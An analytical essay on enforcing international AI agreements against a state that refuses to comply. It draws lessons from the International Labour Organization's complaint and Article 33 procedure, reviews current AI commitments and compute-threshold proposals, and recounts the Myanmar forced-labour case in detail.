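# Enforcing international AI commitments against a defiant state: lessons from the International Labour Organization

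## The problem of a state that refuses to comply

Most governments keep most of their treaties, although no higher authority can force them to. The hard case is a government that has joined a treaty and refuses to change course after an official inquiry finds it in breach. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has dealt with such governments. Article 33 of its constitution lets it ask its members to act against them, and it has done so three times, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. Governments are now making their first agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers and politicians want far stricter ones that limit what anyone may build. Sooner or later, a member would reject such a limit.

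### What makes a state defiant

A defiant state is one that has accepted an obligation, has been found in breach of it by a competent body, and openly refuses to correct the breach. A government that never joined an agreement cannot defy it, however badly it behaves. Until a competent body has made a finding, there is only an accusation, which the government can deny with little consequence.

Many states break rules without being defiant. Some lack the means to comply. A poor country with a handful of labour inspectors cannot police forced labour in its remote provinces, and a country without computer engineers could not check what runs in a data centre there. Money, training and time help in such cases, and punishment usually makes things worse. Other governments dispute what a rule means. If an agreement capped the computation used to train an AI model, a government might argue in good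 faith that later refinement of the model falls outside the cap. A ruling can settle the dispute, and a state that loses but continues anyway has become defiant.

Secret cheating also differs from defiance, because the difficulty lies in detecting it. A government that hides a data centre still believes that exposure would harm it, whereas a defiant government has already decided that it can live with exposure. Further inspections of a defiant government let the other members see how far it has gone but put little extra pressure on it. In practice these categories are hard to separate, because a government that has no intention of complying may plead poverty, and somebody has to judge whether it is unable or unwilling.

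Scholars disagree about how common real defiance is. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, weak capacity and the slowness of social change, which makes sanctions the wrong tool for most of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good largely because states sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the more punishment it takes to keep states in compliance. Either argument could apply to an AI agreement, depending on what it requires. A duty to publish safety tests is fairly easy to meet, but a duty to stop training the most capable models while a rival might be carrying on is a very large sacrifice, and the 1996 argument seems the better guide to that case.

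### Why treaties have no police

A national court can compel a defendant to appear, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Under general treaty law, if one state commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty. That is a reasonable threat in a trade deal, where each side can withdraw its concessions, but a poor one in a treaty that restrains a dangerous technology, because the other states would add to the danger by lifting their own restraints.

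What can still move a state comes down to information, reputation, loss of benefits and coercion.

Information is the mildest form of pressure on a state that refuses to comply. An inquiry's report can give opposition parties, banks, foreign buyers and allied governments information they can act on. Reputation is a second form, because a government known for breaking its word gets worse terms in its next negotiation. This matters much more to a state that wants deals than to one that is already isolated. A state can also lose benefits it used to receive, such as aid, trade preferences, technical help or a vote in an organisation. This works only if the state valued the benefit and cannot find it elsewhere. Coercion inflicts a harm the state would not otherwise suffer, from the freezing of its assets to the use of force. It also hurts the states that apply it, and using it against a nuclear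 power can be reckless. The line between withdrawing benefits and coercion is sometimes blurred, and an export ban can fall on either side.

Governments are more cautious about stronger forms of pressure, and labour standards give a rough measure of this. *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, by Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, reports that the ILO's eight fundamental conventions had over 91 per cent of all possible ratifications, while only about 9 per cent of trade agreements invoked them. The difference is that trade agreements can carry formal dispute settlement and sanctions. Some of the gap also comes from negotiators preferring to cite a different document, since around 68 per cent of trade agreements that mention ILO standards point to a non-binding 1998 declaration on much the same rights. Between 1993 and 2017, 81 of the trade agreements the paper examined, or 29 per cent, had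 labour provisions, but trading partners seldom resorted to sanctions under them and more often rewarded good conduct.

### The International Labour Organization

The ILO, created in 1919 as part of the peace settlement after the First World War, has 187 member states. Unusually, governments share control of it with employers and workers. Each country sends four delegates to the annual assembly, the International Labour Conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers, and each votes separately. The executive council, the Governing Body, has 28 government members, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. Non-government delegates and members therefore hold half the votes in both bodies, so an accused state cannot rely wholly on the courtesy that governments show one another. This arrangement also makes the organisation slow to change. As Jakovleski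 and colleagues argue, the three groups have good reason to protect the positions that the 1919 rules gave them. In the two decades after 1998, the ILO adopted nine binding instruments and 17 non-binding recommendations. Its legal powers against a defiant state remained in place throughout.

### What states have promised about AI

Most international commitments on AI are not legally binding. An exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe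 (2026) announced the first, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, the convention still needed all three ratifications from member states. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

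Even in force, the convention would give its parties little to use against a defiant state. Parties must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. No body can rule that a party is in breach, a government that ignores the convention faces no penalty under it, and a party may leave at about three months' notice. The convention also exempts national security. Each party decides how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all of the most advanced AI. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU and Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, whereas Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The EU will do so through its own AI Act, so a company in Europe may well be fined for a breach, but under EU law rather than the convention.

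The declarations from the AI summits are not binding. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the declarations has a clause on non-compliance, and such a clause would probably have little to enforce, since the texts contain statements of intent and few definite duties. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

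In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. Neither body creates obligations for states or has the power to investigate them.

The two countries that matter most are the United States and China. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a public commitment that China had until then resisted (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,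 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The commitments rest on separate statements by the two governments, and the Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The governments also use different names for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese foreign ministry calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

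The channel may still be worth having. Analysts told reporters that working groups of this sort could keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But it would be hard to show that a state had broken the arrangement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would call for an alert or what notice each side would owe the other. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

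The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced another undertaking, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television the next day. In one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version covers a drone choosing a target, but the second may not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. There is little sign that a firmer agreement will follow. At the same gathering, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation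 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump had already been reluctant to add guardrails in September, for fear of losing the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Strictly speaking, no state can yet be defiant over AI. Most of these arrangements impose no legal obligations, and none gives any body the authority to find a breach. A 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence provides for both legal obligations and such a body, but it was written by researchers, not governments.

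### Chips, compute and FLOP

Proposals for stricter agreements usually start with hardware. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which companies do on specialised processors, called AI chips, that they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

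The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Ten thousand H200s, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that total poses a systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the model's maker. A legal line of this kind is called a compute threshold. Compute thresholds appeal to treaty drafters because chips are expensive physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, so inspectors can count them.

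One state can also withhold advanced chips from another, as the United States already does with China. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reports. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to rented chips in data centres abroad. Bessent added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and was "probably many years behind". He is an interested party, and even if his estimate is right, US leverage shrinks as China's own chips improve.

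These controls are American policy. No agreement defines what China would have to do to have them lifted, and no outside body decides whether China has done it. A treaty limiting AI could likewise leave each member free to punish whomever it likes, or it could specify in advance who judges a breach, how long the offender has to correct it, and what happens if it refuses.

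## How an ILO complaint becomes an Article 33 measure

The ILO's procedure against a defiant state starts with routine paperwork and can end in a vote of the whole membership, but at almost every stage someone can decide not to take it further. Articles 26 to 34 of the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), which the Conference has amended several times, set out the rules for complaints. A state can face a complaint only under a convention it has ratified.

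### Reports and comments

Most supervision happens without any complaint. Article 22 obliges members to report every year on the conventions they have ratified, but in practice the ILO has spaced the reports further apart. *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations* (Nunes Chaib, 2017) gave the interval as three years for the most important conventions and five for the technical ones. Governments must also send copies of their reports to national employers' and workers' organisations, which can send the ILO their own comments and point out anything the government left out. *The ILO System of Supervision and Compliance Control* (Romano, 1996) reports that the ILO received 159 such comments in 1995, 121 of them from workers' organisations.

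The Committee of Experts, 20 lawyers who serve in a personal capacity, reads all this. The Director-General, who heads the ILO's staff, nominates them, and the Governing Body appoints them by simple majority for three years at a time. They try to reach consensus on what to write. When they want more information, they send the government a direct request, which they leave out of their annual report. When a breach persists, they publish an observation. A separate committee of government, employer and worker delegates then picks about 25 observations to discuss at the Conference and invites the governments concerned to explain themselves. In 2012 the employers and workers could not agree on a list, so that committee discussed no cases, as the International Court of Justice recounted in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

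Neither committee can order a government to do anything. A case can stay at this level for decades while the experts repeat much the same observation. But a complainant does not have to wait for them, because Article 26 allows a complaint without earlier comments.

### Filing a complaint

Another member state can file an Article 26 complaint if it has ratified the same convention. So can any single delegate to the Conference, and the Governing Body can open a case on its own initiative. A trade union cannot file in its own name, though a workers' delegate can do it instead. (Unions and employers' associations do have a milder procedure, the representation under Article 24, but the most it usually leads to is publication of the charge and the government's reply.)

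The complainant need not have suffered any harm. Romano explains that a state that ratifies a labour convention owes its duties to all the other parties, so any of them may object, whereas under a treaty on diplomatic relations two states owe duties to each other. The complainant also does not need a clean record. In the early 1960s Portugal complained about forced labour in Liberia while the ILO was still examining Ghana's complaint about forced labour against Portugal. An accused government cannot quickly escape its obligations by leaving the organisation, because withdrawal takes two years and the conventions it has ratified continue to bind it for the period each one sets.

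The Governing Body then decides whether to appoint a Commission of Inquiry. It may ask the accused government for a reply first. The ILO constitution sets no majority for this decision and lets the Governing Body make its own rules. In practice, members look for consensus and, if that fails, vote by simple majority. Governments hold half the seats and employers and workers hold the other half, so neither half can carry a motion alone if everyone votes. The accused government may join the discussion even if it has no seat. The Governing Body does not judge at this stage whether the charge is true, and nobody can appeal its decision.

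Most complaints get no further than this. The human rights federation FIDH, in *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*, counted around 35 complaints and 14 commissions. It notes that some complaints lapse, while the ILO handles others through milder measures, such as appointing a special representative. Others end in a deal, as when a complaint against Saudi Arabia closed in November 2026 after the government reached an agreement with workers' representatives. Amnesty International USA's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2026) criticised that closure as premature, and Kunti's *Qatar bis repetita* (2026) likened it to Qatar's earlier settlement.

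### The inquiry

A commission has three members, usually senior judges or eminent scholars. The Director-General proposes them and the Governing Body appoints them, without consulting the parties. In older kinds of international inquiry, the parties chose the investigators, so a hostile government could easily stall.

The commissioners decide their own procedure, which by the 1990s had settled into the pattern Romano describes. They first ask the parties for written statements, and may also ask other governments, unions and private organisations. Article 27 requires every ILO member to hand over any relevant information it holds, even if the case doesn't involve that member. The commissioners hear witnesses in private, and each side may question them. Sometimes the commissioners also visit the country, after asking the government not to punish anyone for talking to them. On these visits they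 set their own itinerary, travel without an escort from either party and interview people with no official in the room.

The commissioners need the government's consent to visit the country, but not to hold an inquiry. When Poland refused all co-operation in 1983, they reached a conclusion using published Polish laws, Poland's statements to other ILO bodies and witnesses with recent experience of its unions. This approach works reasonably well for labour law, because a ban on independent unions has to appear in a statute or in the experience of a great many people. It would work less well for a breach that only a few officials knew about.

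The commissioners' report sets out the facts and recommends steps, with a time limit for each. The ILO's constitution has no rule on how the three commissioners should vote. According to Romano, every inquiry up to 1996 found the state's law or practice at odds with the convention or with the spirit of the ILO's constitution. A government that wants to avoid an adverse finding therefore does best to fight at the earlier stage, in the Governing Body, where much of the lobbying takes place. The commissioners have no part in seeing that anyone acts on the report once they have delivered it.

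### Three months to answer

The Director-General publishes the report and sends it to the governments in the case. Each has three months to say whether it accepts the recommendations and, if not, whether it will take the complaint to the International Court of Justice. The Court can affirm, change or reverse anything in the report, and its decision is final.

No government had appealed to the Court by 1996, and none appears to have done so since. An appeal risks turning a commission's non-binding recommendations into a binding judgment. It is also unclear who would oppose the appeal if a workers' delegate had filed the complaint, because only states can be parties to a case before the Court.

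A government can also accept the report, or reject it and do nothing more. Romano reports that most have accepted. The findings stand even if a government rejects them, and the constitution sets no penalty for failing to reply. Because governments can reject a report, many scholars have called the procedure conciliation rather than adjudication. Romano prefers "quasi-judicial" because a conciliator looks for terms both sides can accept, while a commission assesses whether the state has complied with the convention.

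### The vote under Article 33

If the state does not carry out the recommendations in time, the Governing Body may recommend action to the Conference, but it does not have to and has no deadline. Nearly nineteen years passed between the report on Belarus and the Article 33 resolution of 2023. If the Governing Body does recommend action, the Conference decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, provided they total at least half the number of delegates attending. Adopting a new convention, or even a non-binding recommendation, requires two-thirds. No country has a veto. The Belarus resolution passed by 301 votes to 54 with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast (2023).

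The founders designed a stricter procedure. Under the original constitution, Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, the commissioners had to state in their report which economic measures, if any, would be appropriate against a government that defaulted. If the government then missed its deadline, any other member could apply those measures without a further vote by the Governing Body or the Conference. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, could revise the measures on appeal. A government deciding whether to comply therefore knew what measures it would probably face if it refused. Even in 1919, though, members were allowed to impose the measures but not required to.

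The Conference replaced this scheme on 9 October 1946, according to Australia's *International Labour Organisation Act 1947*. Since the change took effect in 1948, the Governing Body has been able to recommend "such action as it may deem wise and expedient to secure compliance".

The new wording brought some gains. The action need not be economic, so the Conference can send monitors, offer help or ask other UN bodies to step in. It can also take account of what has happened since the inquiry, which may be a great deal. A resolution carries the authority of a majority that includes employers and workers, who would bear much of the cost of any sanctions. The ILO also had less need for economic sanctions of its own, because a year earlier the UN Charter had given the Security Council the power to order them.

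However, the 1946 text moved the choice of penalty from independent investigators to two political bodies, each of which can decline to act. It also removed individual members' express permission to apply economic measures. Nobody can now tell an accused government in advance what penalty it would face. This may be the most important change for a defiant state, which is weighing the consequences of refusal. We can only guess how much the old version would have achieved, since members never used its economic measures. Romano found only one attempt to use the complaints procedure before the 1960s, a tentative one in 1934.

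### What a resolution obliges anyone to do

An Article 33 resolution is a recommendation. The Conference can use it to invite governments, employers and workers to review their relations with the state and make sure that those relations do not help it continue the breach, as happened with Myanmar in 2000. Each member then decides whether anything needs to change. A government may ban imports, write a letter or conclude that its existing relations are harmless, all without breaking the ILO's rules. At most, a lawyer could argue that members must give the request honest consideration.

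The Conference has firmer control over the ILO itself. It can tell the Director-General to cut off assistance or to ask other international organisations to review their programmes, and it can keep the case on the agenda. The ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025) shows that the Governing Body was still considering Belarus in March 2025, nearly two years after the vote.

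A resolution also helps a government that already wants to impose sanctions to present them as a response to an international finding rather than a private quarrel. It is less certain whether the resolution would excuse sanctions that break another treaty. A state that banned imports could cite it in a trade dispute, but no World Trade Organization panel has ruled on the point.

### Asking for the measures to end

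Under Article 34, the defaulting government may at any time declare that it now complies and ask the Governing Body to appoint a new Commission of Inquiry to check. The second inquiry follows the same rules as the first, including the three months to reply and the possible appeal to the Court. If the new commission finds in the government's favour, the Governing Body must at once recommend an end to the measures. The Versailles text went further and required the other governments to stop their economic measures immediately. Today a member that chose to impose sanctions after a resolution may keep them for as long as it likes, so a favourable report is worth less to the defaulting state than it was under the Versailles text.

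The state in default has to ask for the inquiry and open itself to a second investigation, while the measures stay in place and have no expiry date. Romano writes that the government can demand an inquiry, but the constitution provides only that it may request one, and does not make clear whether the Governing Body may refuse. The Conference can also lift measures without a request or an inquiry, as it did for Myanmar in 2013.

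### Why so few cases get this far

The Governing Body had appointed 15 commissions of inquiry by March 2025, according to *国际劳工组织监督制度*, a factsheet on the supervisory system from the International Organisation of Employers. Article 33 has been used three times, each after a different commission, so about one commission in five has led to its use.

This is partly because governments usually accept the report. Accepting it is easy, but Article 33 depends on whether the state has carried out the recommendations, so a government that agrees to everything and changes nothing is still open to measures. Acceptance does delay them, though, by giving the government's allies in the Governing Body a reason to wait for one more progress report.

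Politics probably explains more. Romano attributes the growth in complaints between the 1960s and the 1980s to the Cold War and decolonisation. More than 20 complaints and nine commissions date from 1960 to 1995, but the Governing Body set up no commission between 1989 and the time he was writing. The targets included Portugal, Greece, Chile, Poland and Romania, all of them already under heavy pressure from abroad over other matters. Romano doubts that the ILO's part was decisive in such cases, and credits the return of free unions in Poland mainly to Solidarity and to change in the Soviet Union. It seems that an inquiry goes ahead most easily when a state has few allies, and the same conditions must hold twice more before measures are adopted. Lack of proof can hardly be the obstacle, since commissions have regularly found against the state.

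Using Article 33 also carries risks for the ILO. Its staff need a government's permission to work in the country, and a resolution that most members ignored would show how little the organisation can do. Holding Article 33 in reserve may well be more useful than invoking it, at least against a government that still cares about its standing. The three cases that reached a resolution are therefore a poor sample. Everything milder had failed in those cases, so we can learn little from them about how many other governments gave way earlier because they feared the same treatment.

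### Disputes over what a convention means

A government may reject a finding because it reads the convention differently. Article 37 of the constitution sends any dispute over a convention's meaning to the International Court of Justice. The Governing Body may also set up a tribunal for quicker rulings, under rules that the Conference approves. Before the recent case, the ILO had asked a court to interpret a convention only once, and had never asked this Court, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice*.

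The recent case concerned Convention No. 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, which does not mention strikes. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the convention covered them. From 1989 the employers disputed both that reading and the experts' authority to give one. This dispute stopped the Conference committee's work in 2012, and the committee has since omitted the right to strike from its conclusions on individual countries. After years of failed negotiation, the workers' group and 36 governments asked for the dispute to go to the Court (ILO 2023), and the Governing Body agreed in November 2023.

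The Court rejected one participant's argument that it should not rule because the employers and workers had not both consented and ought to settle the matter themselves. It noted that the two sides had tried at length to settle it, and that no rule required them to exhaust the ILO's internal procedures first. On 21 May 2026 it held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. Article 3 gives unions the right to organise their "activities", and the majority found that a strike falls within the ordinary meaning of that word. The majority gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, but only as support for a conclusion it had already reached from the text. The drafting history was inconclusive.

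The opinion is formally advisory and does not bind states, although it would bind any tribunal that the Governing Body set up under Article 37. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) treats it as a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. Asking the Court worked as a way to tell honest disagreement from defiance, because a government can no longer plausibly claim that the convention doesn't cover strikes at all. It was also very slow. The Court took two and a half years to answer a question that the Governing Body had called urgent, and the answer came 37 years after the employers first raised their objection.

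The International Court of Justice's answer is also narrow, as it expressly left open the content and scope of the right to strike and the conditions for using it. The workers' original request included a second question about whether the Committee of Experts may define those limits, but the text the Governing Body voted on omitted it. According to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026), the Governing Body was due to consider its next steps in November 2026. In the meantime, a government that forbids strikes in hospitals or ports, for example, can accept the Court's opinion in full and still deny that the experts have any authority to object.

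## Myanmar, 1996 to 2013: the first use

Myanmar's quarrel with the ILO had little to do with the meaning of a convention. The country ratified the Forced Labour Convention (No. 29) in 1955, during a short democratic period after independence. But it kept two laws from 1907, when Britain ruled it, under which soldiers, police and officials could requisition labour. ILO supervisors had been objecting to the Village Act and the Towns Act since 1962. The government replied that it had not used the powers since 1967 and was reviewing both laws with a view to repeal. In 1988 the army crushed a mass protest movement and set up a new ruling council, and in 1990 it allowed an election and then ignored the result. (It also changed the country's name from Burma in 1989, so many documents of the period use the old name.)

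### The complaint of 1996

In January 1993 an international trade union federation filed a representation, an ILO procedure milder than a complaint, objecting to the army's practice of seizing civilians to carry its supplies. The Governing Body adopted a report in November 1994, with no visible effect. On 20 June 1996, 25 workers' delegates to the Conference filed a complaint under Article 26, reproduced in the ILO's *Forced labour in Myanmar (Burma)* (1998). They alleged that the authorities were now using forced labour on railways, roads and other building projects, many of them meant to promote tourism, and that the abuse affected hundreds of thousands of people.

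The signatories came from countries as different as the United States, Zimbabwe, India and Malaysia. The Indian and Malaysian governments later voted against measures on Myanmar, so if only governments could have filed complaints, no one from either country would have joined this one.

The Governing Body took nine months to order an inquiry. In November 1996 it asked the government to reply by the end of January, and the reply came a few days late. In March 1997 the Governing Body appointed three commissioners: Sir William Douglas, a former chief justice of Barbados; P. N. Bhagwati, a former chief justice of India; and Robyn Layton, an Australian barrister and former judge. All three sat on the Committee of Experts, which had criticised Myanmar for years. They knew the case well, though a government could reasonably have asked whether they had already made up their minds.

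### An inquiry without access

The junta sent the commissioners written comments but would not let them into the country, so they collected evidence along its borders (Mathieson 2013, in a review of *Ending Forced Labour in Myanmar*). They invited information from other governments, international organisations, campaign groups and the companies named in the complaint. They heard witnesses at a formal session and then travelled to India, Bangladesh and Thailand to interview more people.

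Witnesses who have fled a government may exaggerate, and the commissioners discussed in their report how much weight to give such testimony. They checked it in two ways. First, they compared accounts from different regions, which described much the same method. The army or a senior official ordered the village head to send a certain number of people or complete a certain task, and the village head told households to supply the labour. Second, they obtained copies of the orders, many of which were in writing, and printed samples in an appendix. Because the government requisitioned labour through thousands of village heads, much of the evidence was outside its control, so its refusal of access hurt this inquiry less than it would have hurt one into a single closed site.

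In their report of 2 July 1998, the commissioners found that Myanmar was violating the convention in law and in "widespread and systematic" practice. People had to carry loads for troops, build and serve army camps, farm, log, lay roads and railways, and clean towns. Children and elderly people had to work too, and the burden seemed to fall most heavily on ethnic minorities, including the Rohingya. Those who refused or were too slow risked prosecution, extortion, beatings, rape and murder. Estimates of the scale were rough. The Global Policy Forum cites an ILO figure of more than 800,000 victims, while Mathieson mentions an estimate that on any given day in the mid-1990s, a million people were working on infrastructure projects against their will.

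The commissioners made three recommendations. The government should bring the Village Act and the Towns Act into line with the convention. The authorities, and the army in particular, should stop imposing forced labour in practice. And the courts should strictly enforce section 374 of the Penal Code, which already made it a crime to exact forced labour. In its summary of the report, the U.S. Department of Labor adds that secret directives would not be enough, and that the government had to make its instructions known to every level of the military and to the whole population. In June 1995 the head of the junta had issued an order against unpaid labour on development projects, but the practice continued.

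Some of these recommendations were much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone could read a new law, and prosecutions would appear in court records. But to find out whether a battalion in a remote border district had stopped seizing porters, somebody had to go there or talk safely to people who lived there. Much of the ILO's later effort went into making such visits and conversations possible.

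### From the report to the resolution

Richard Horsey, who later represented the ILO in Myanmar, notes that the government neither accepted the findings nor appealed to the International Court of Justice. The government made a small concession on 14 May 1999, when it ordered officials to temporarily stop using their powers under the two acts. Both of the ILO's supervisory committees judged the order insufficient.

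In June 1999 the Conference used its powers over the ILO itself. It stopped all technical cooperation with Myanmar except direct help in carrying out the recommendations, and it barred the government from ILO meetings except those with the same purpose (ILO (1999)). It did not need Article 33 to impose these limits. They did the junta very little harm, since a government that rejects labour standards is unlikely to value seminars about them, although exclusion may have hurt its pride.

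The Conference adopted the Article 33 resolution in June 2000. Its main clause recommended that governments, employers and workers review their relations with Myanmar and ensure that its government could not use them to continue or extend forced labour. The Conference also asked other international organisations to reconsider their cooperation with Myanmar, asked the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) to put the case on its agenda, and arranged for its own standards committee to keep discussing it. The resolution did not specify any product to ban or amount of trade to cut, or define an "appropriate" measure.

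But it did set a deadline. The measures would take effect on 30 November 2000 unless the government had acted by then, and the Governing Body would decide in mid-November whether it had. ILO missions went to Myanmar in May and October to help. On 27 October the junta made a much larger concession than its first order. It issued a second order that, for the first time, prohibited forced labour by all authorities, including the army.

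On 16 November the Governing Body let the measures go ahead anyway. IndustriALL (2000), the website of a global union federation, reports that the vote was overwhelming, with Russia, China, India and Malaysia against. It also reports that the junta, when asked whether the national media were publicising the order, replied that there was no point because many people were illiterate and too poor to own radios. The commissioners had asked for public instructions because unpublicised ones had failed before, so members had good reason to doubt that the new order would reach the villages. Still, a government that is penalised despite making its biggest concession may conclude that concessions are pointless. Myanmar continued to negotiate, perhaps because the measures were so light.

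### A muted response at the United Nations

Western governments raised the ILO's resolution in other parts of the UN. In April 2001, a group of mainly European states sponsored a draft resolution at the UN Commission on Human Rights, *Situation of human rights in Myanmar* (2001). It deplored forced labour, set out what the ILO had asked of its members and urged Myanmar to let the ILO establish a presence there.

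ECOSOC did far less. In *Developments concerning the question of the observance by the Government of Myanmar* (2001), dated 25 July, the council took note of the latest ILO discussion, a planned ILO visit and the Governing Body's coming examination of the results, and asked the Secretary-General to keep it informed. It asked nothing of Myanmar or of any other state. The council adopted the text without a vote, according to the United Nations (2001), which usually means that the drafters have removed anything a member might object to. Russia, China and other sceptical governments had more influence over the wording in a body seeking consensus than at the ILO, where Russia and China could only vote against the measures and lose.

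### What other states and companies did

Few governments seem to have changed their dealings with Myanmar because of the resolution. In March 2005 the Governing Body acknowledged that most ILO members had taken a "wait-and-see" attitude since the ILO and the junta began talking in 2001. The European Union and the United States took the two largest economic measures against Myanmar in this period, and these were linked to the ILO in more complicated ways.

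The EU acted first. In March 1997, the month the Governing Body appointed the commissioners, it responded to forced labour in Myanmar by withdrawing the reduced tariffs the country received as a developing country. The Article 33 resolution cannot have caused this, because it came more than three years later. The ILO had much more influence over how the measure ended. EU rules made the return of the reduced tariffs depend on a finding that the abuse had stopped, and officials based that finding on the ILO's work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2012) goes through the ILO's latest conclusions one by one and then declares that violations were no longer "serious and systematic". A regulation that took effect in July 2013 restored the reduced tariffs retroactively from 13 June 2012 (Parltrack), the day the Conference had lifted most of its own measures.

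The American law came in July 2003, after the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy was attacked and she was arrested. The House of Representatives passed the Burmese Freedom and Democracy Act by 418 votes to 2 and the Senate by 94 to 1, according to USINFO's *Assault on Freedom in Burma Will Not Stand, Senators Say* (2003). The act banned imports from Myanmar, and an executive order froze the assets of senior officials. The White House's *Statement on Signing the Burmese Freedom and Democracy Act of 2003* (2003) gives the purpose as the release of Aung San Suu Kyi and other political prisoners and a move towards democracy, and does not present the ban as a response to the ILO. But the act cites the ILO's 2000 resolution among its reasons and requires the Secretary of State to consult the ILO before reporting that forced labour has ended.

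The resolution therefore gave Congress a respectable argument for something it wanted to do anyway. But the ban was a poor tool against forced labour, because Congress would lift it only if the junta also made progress towards releasing all political prisoners, allowing freedom of speech and agreeing to hand power to an elected government. Even ending forced labour completely would not have lifted the ban, so the junta had no reason to do it for the sake of American trade. The ban also had gaps. EarthRights, a campaign group, notes that most Burmese teak was already reaching the United States through third countries before 2003, and that importers could keep buying it that way.

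Some companies left as well. The British firm Premier Oil sold its gas interests in 2002, and British American Tobacco withdrew in 2003 after the British government asked it to. Campaigners had been pressing both companies for years over the junta's whole record, and it is hard to say how much pressure the ILO added. The French company Total, a partner in the Yadana gas pipeline that featured in the original complaint, stayed until 2022. Myanmar's neighbours kept trading with it throughout, and the junta earned more and more from gas exports to Thailand while the measures were in force.

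### From legal orders to a liaison officer

The junta's concessions after 2000 mostly concerned the ILO's access to the country. In 2001 it agreed to let an ILO High-Level Team assess whether its orders were working. The team visited in September and October and found that the orders had had "little if any impact". According to the ILO's *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023), the report of a later inquiry that recounts the whole case, nobody had been prosecuted under section 374 since the orders were issued. A case could proceed only if the victim complained to the police or a court, and most people were too frightened to complain or trusted neither.

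The army also had a practical reason to carry on. Mathieson explains that under what it called its self-sufficiency policy, it had cut the rations it sent to frontline units and left them to live off local people. An order from the capital to stop would not have given those units food or a way to carry ammunition. Myanmar's Ministry of Labour once asked the ILO to supply "a small stock of asses" to replace civilian porters, a request that perhaps reflected a real lack of transport. The junta was defiant, rejecting the findings and protecting the offenders, but ending the practice would also have cost money that it preferred to spend elsewhere.

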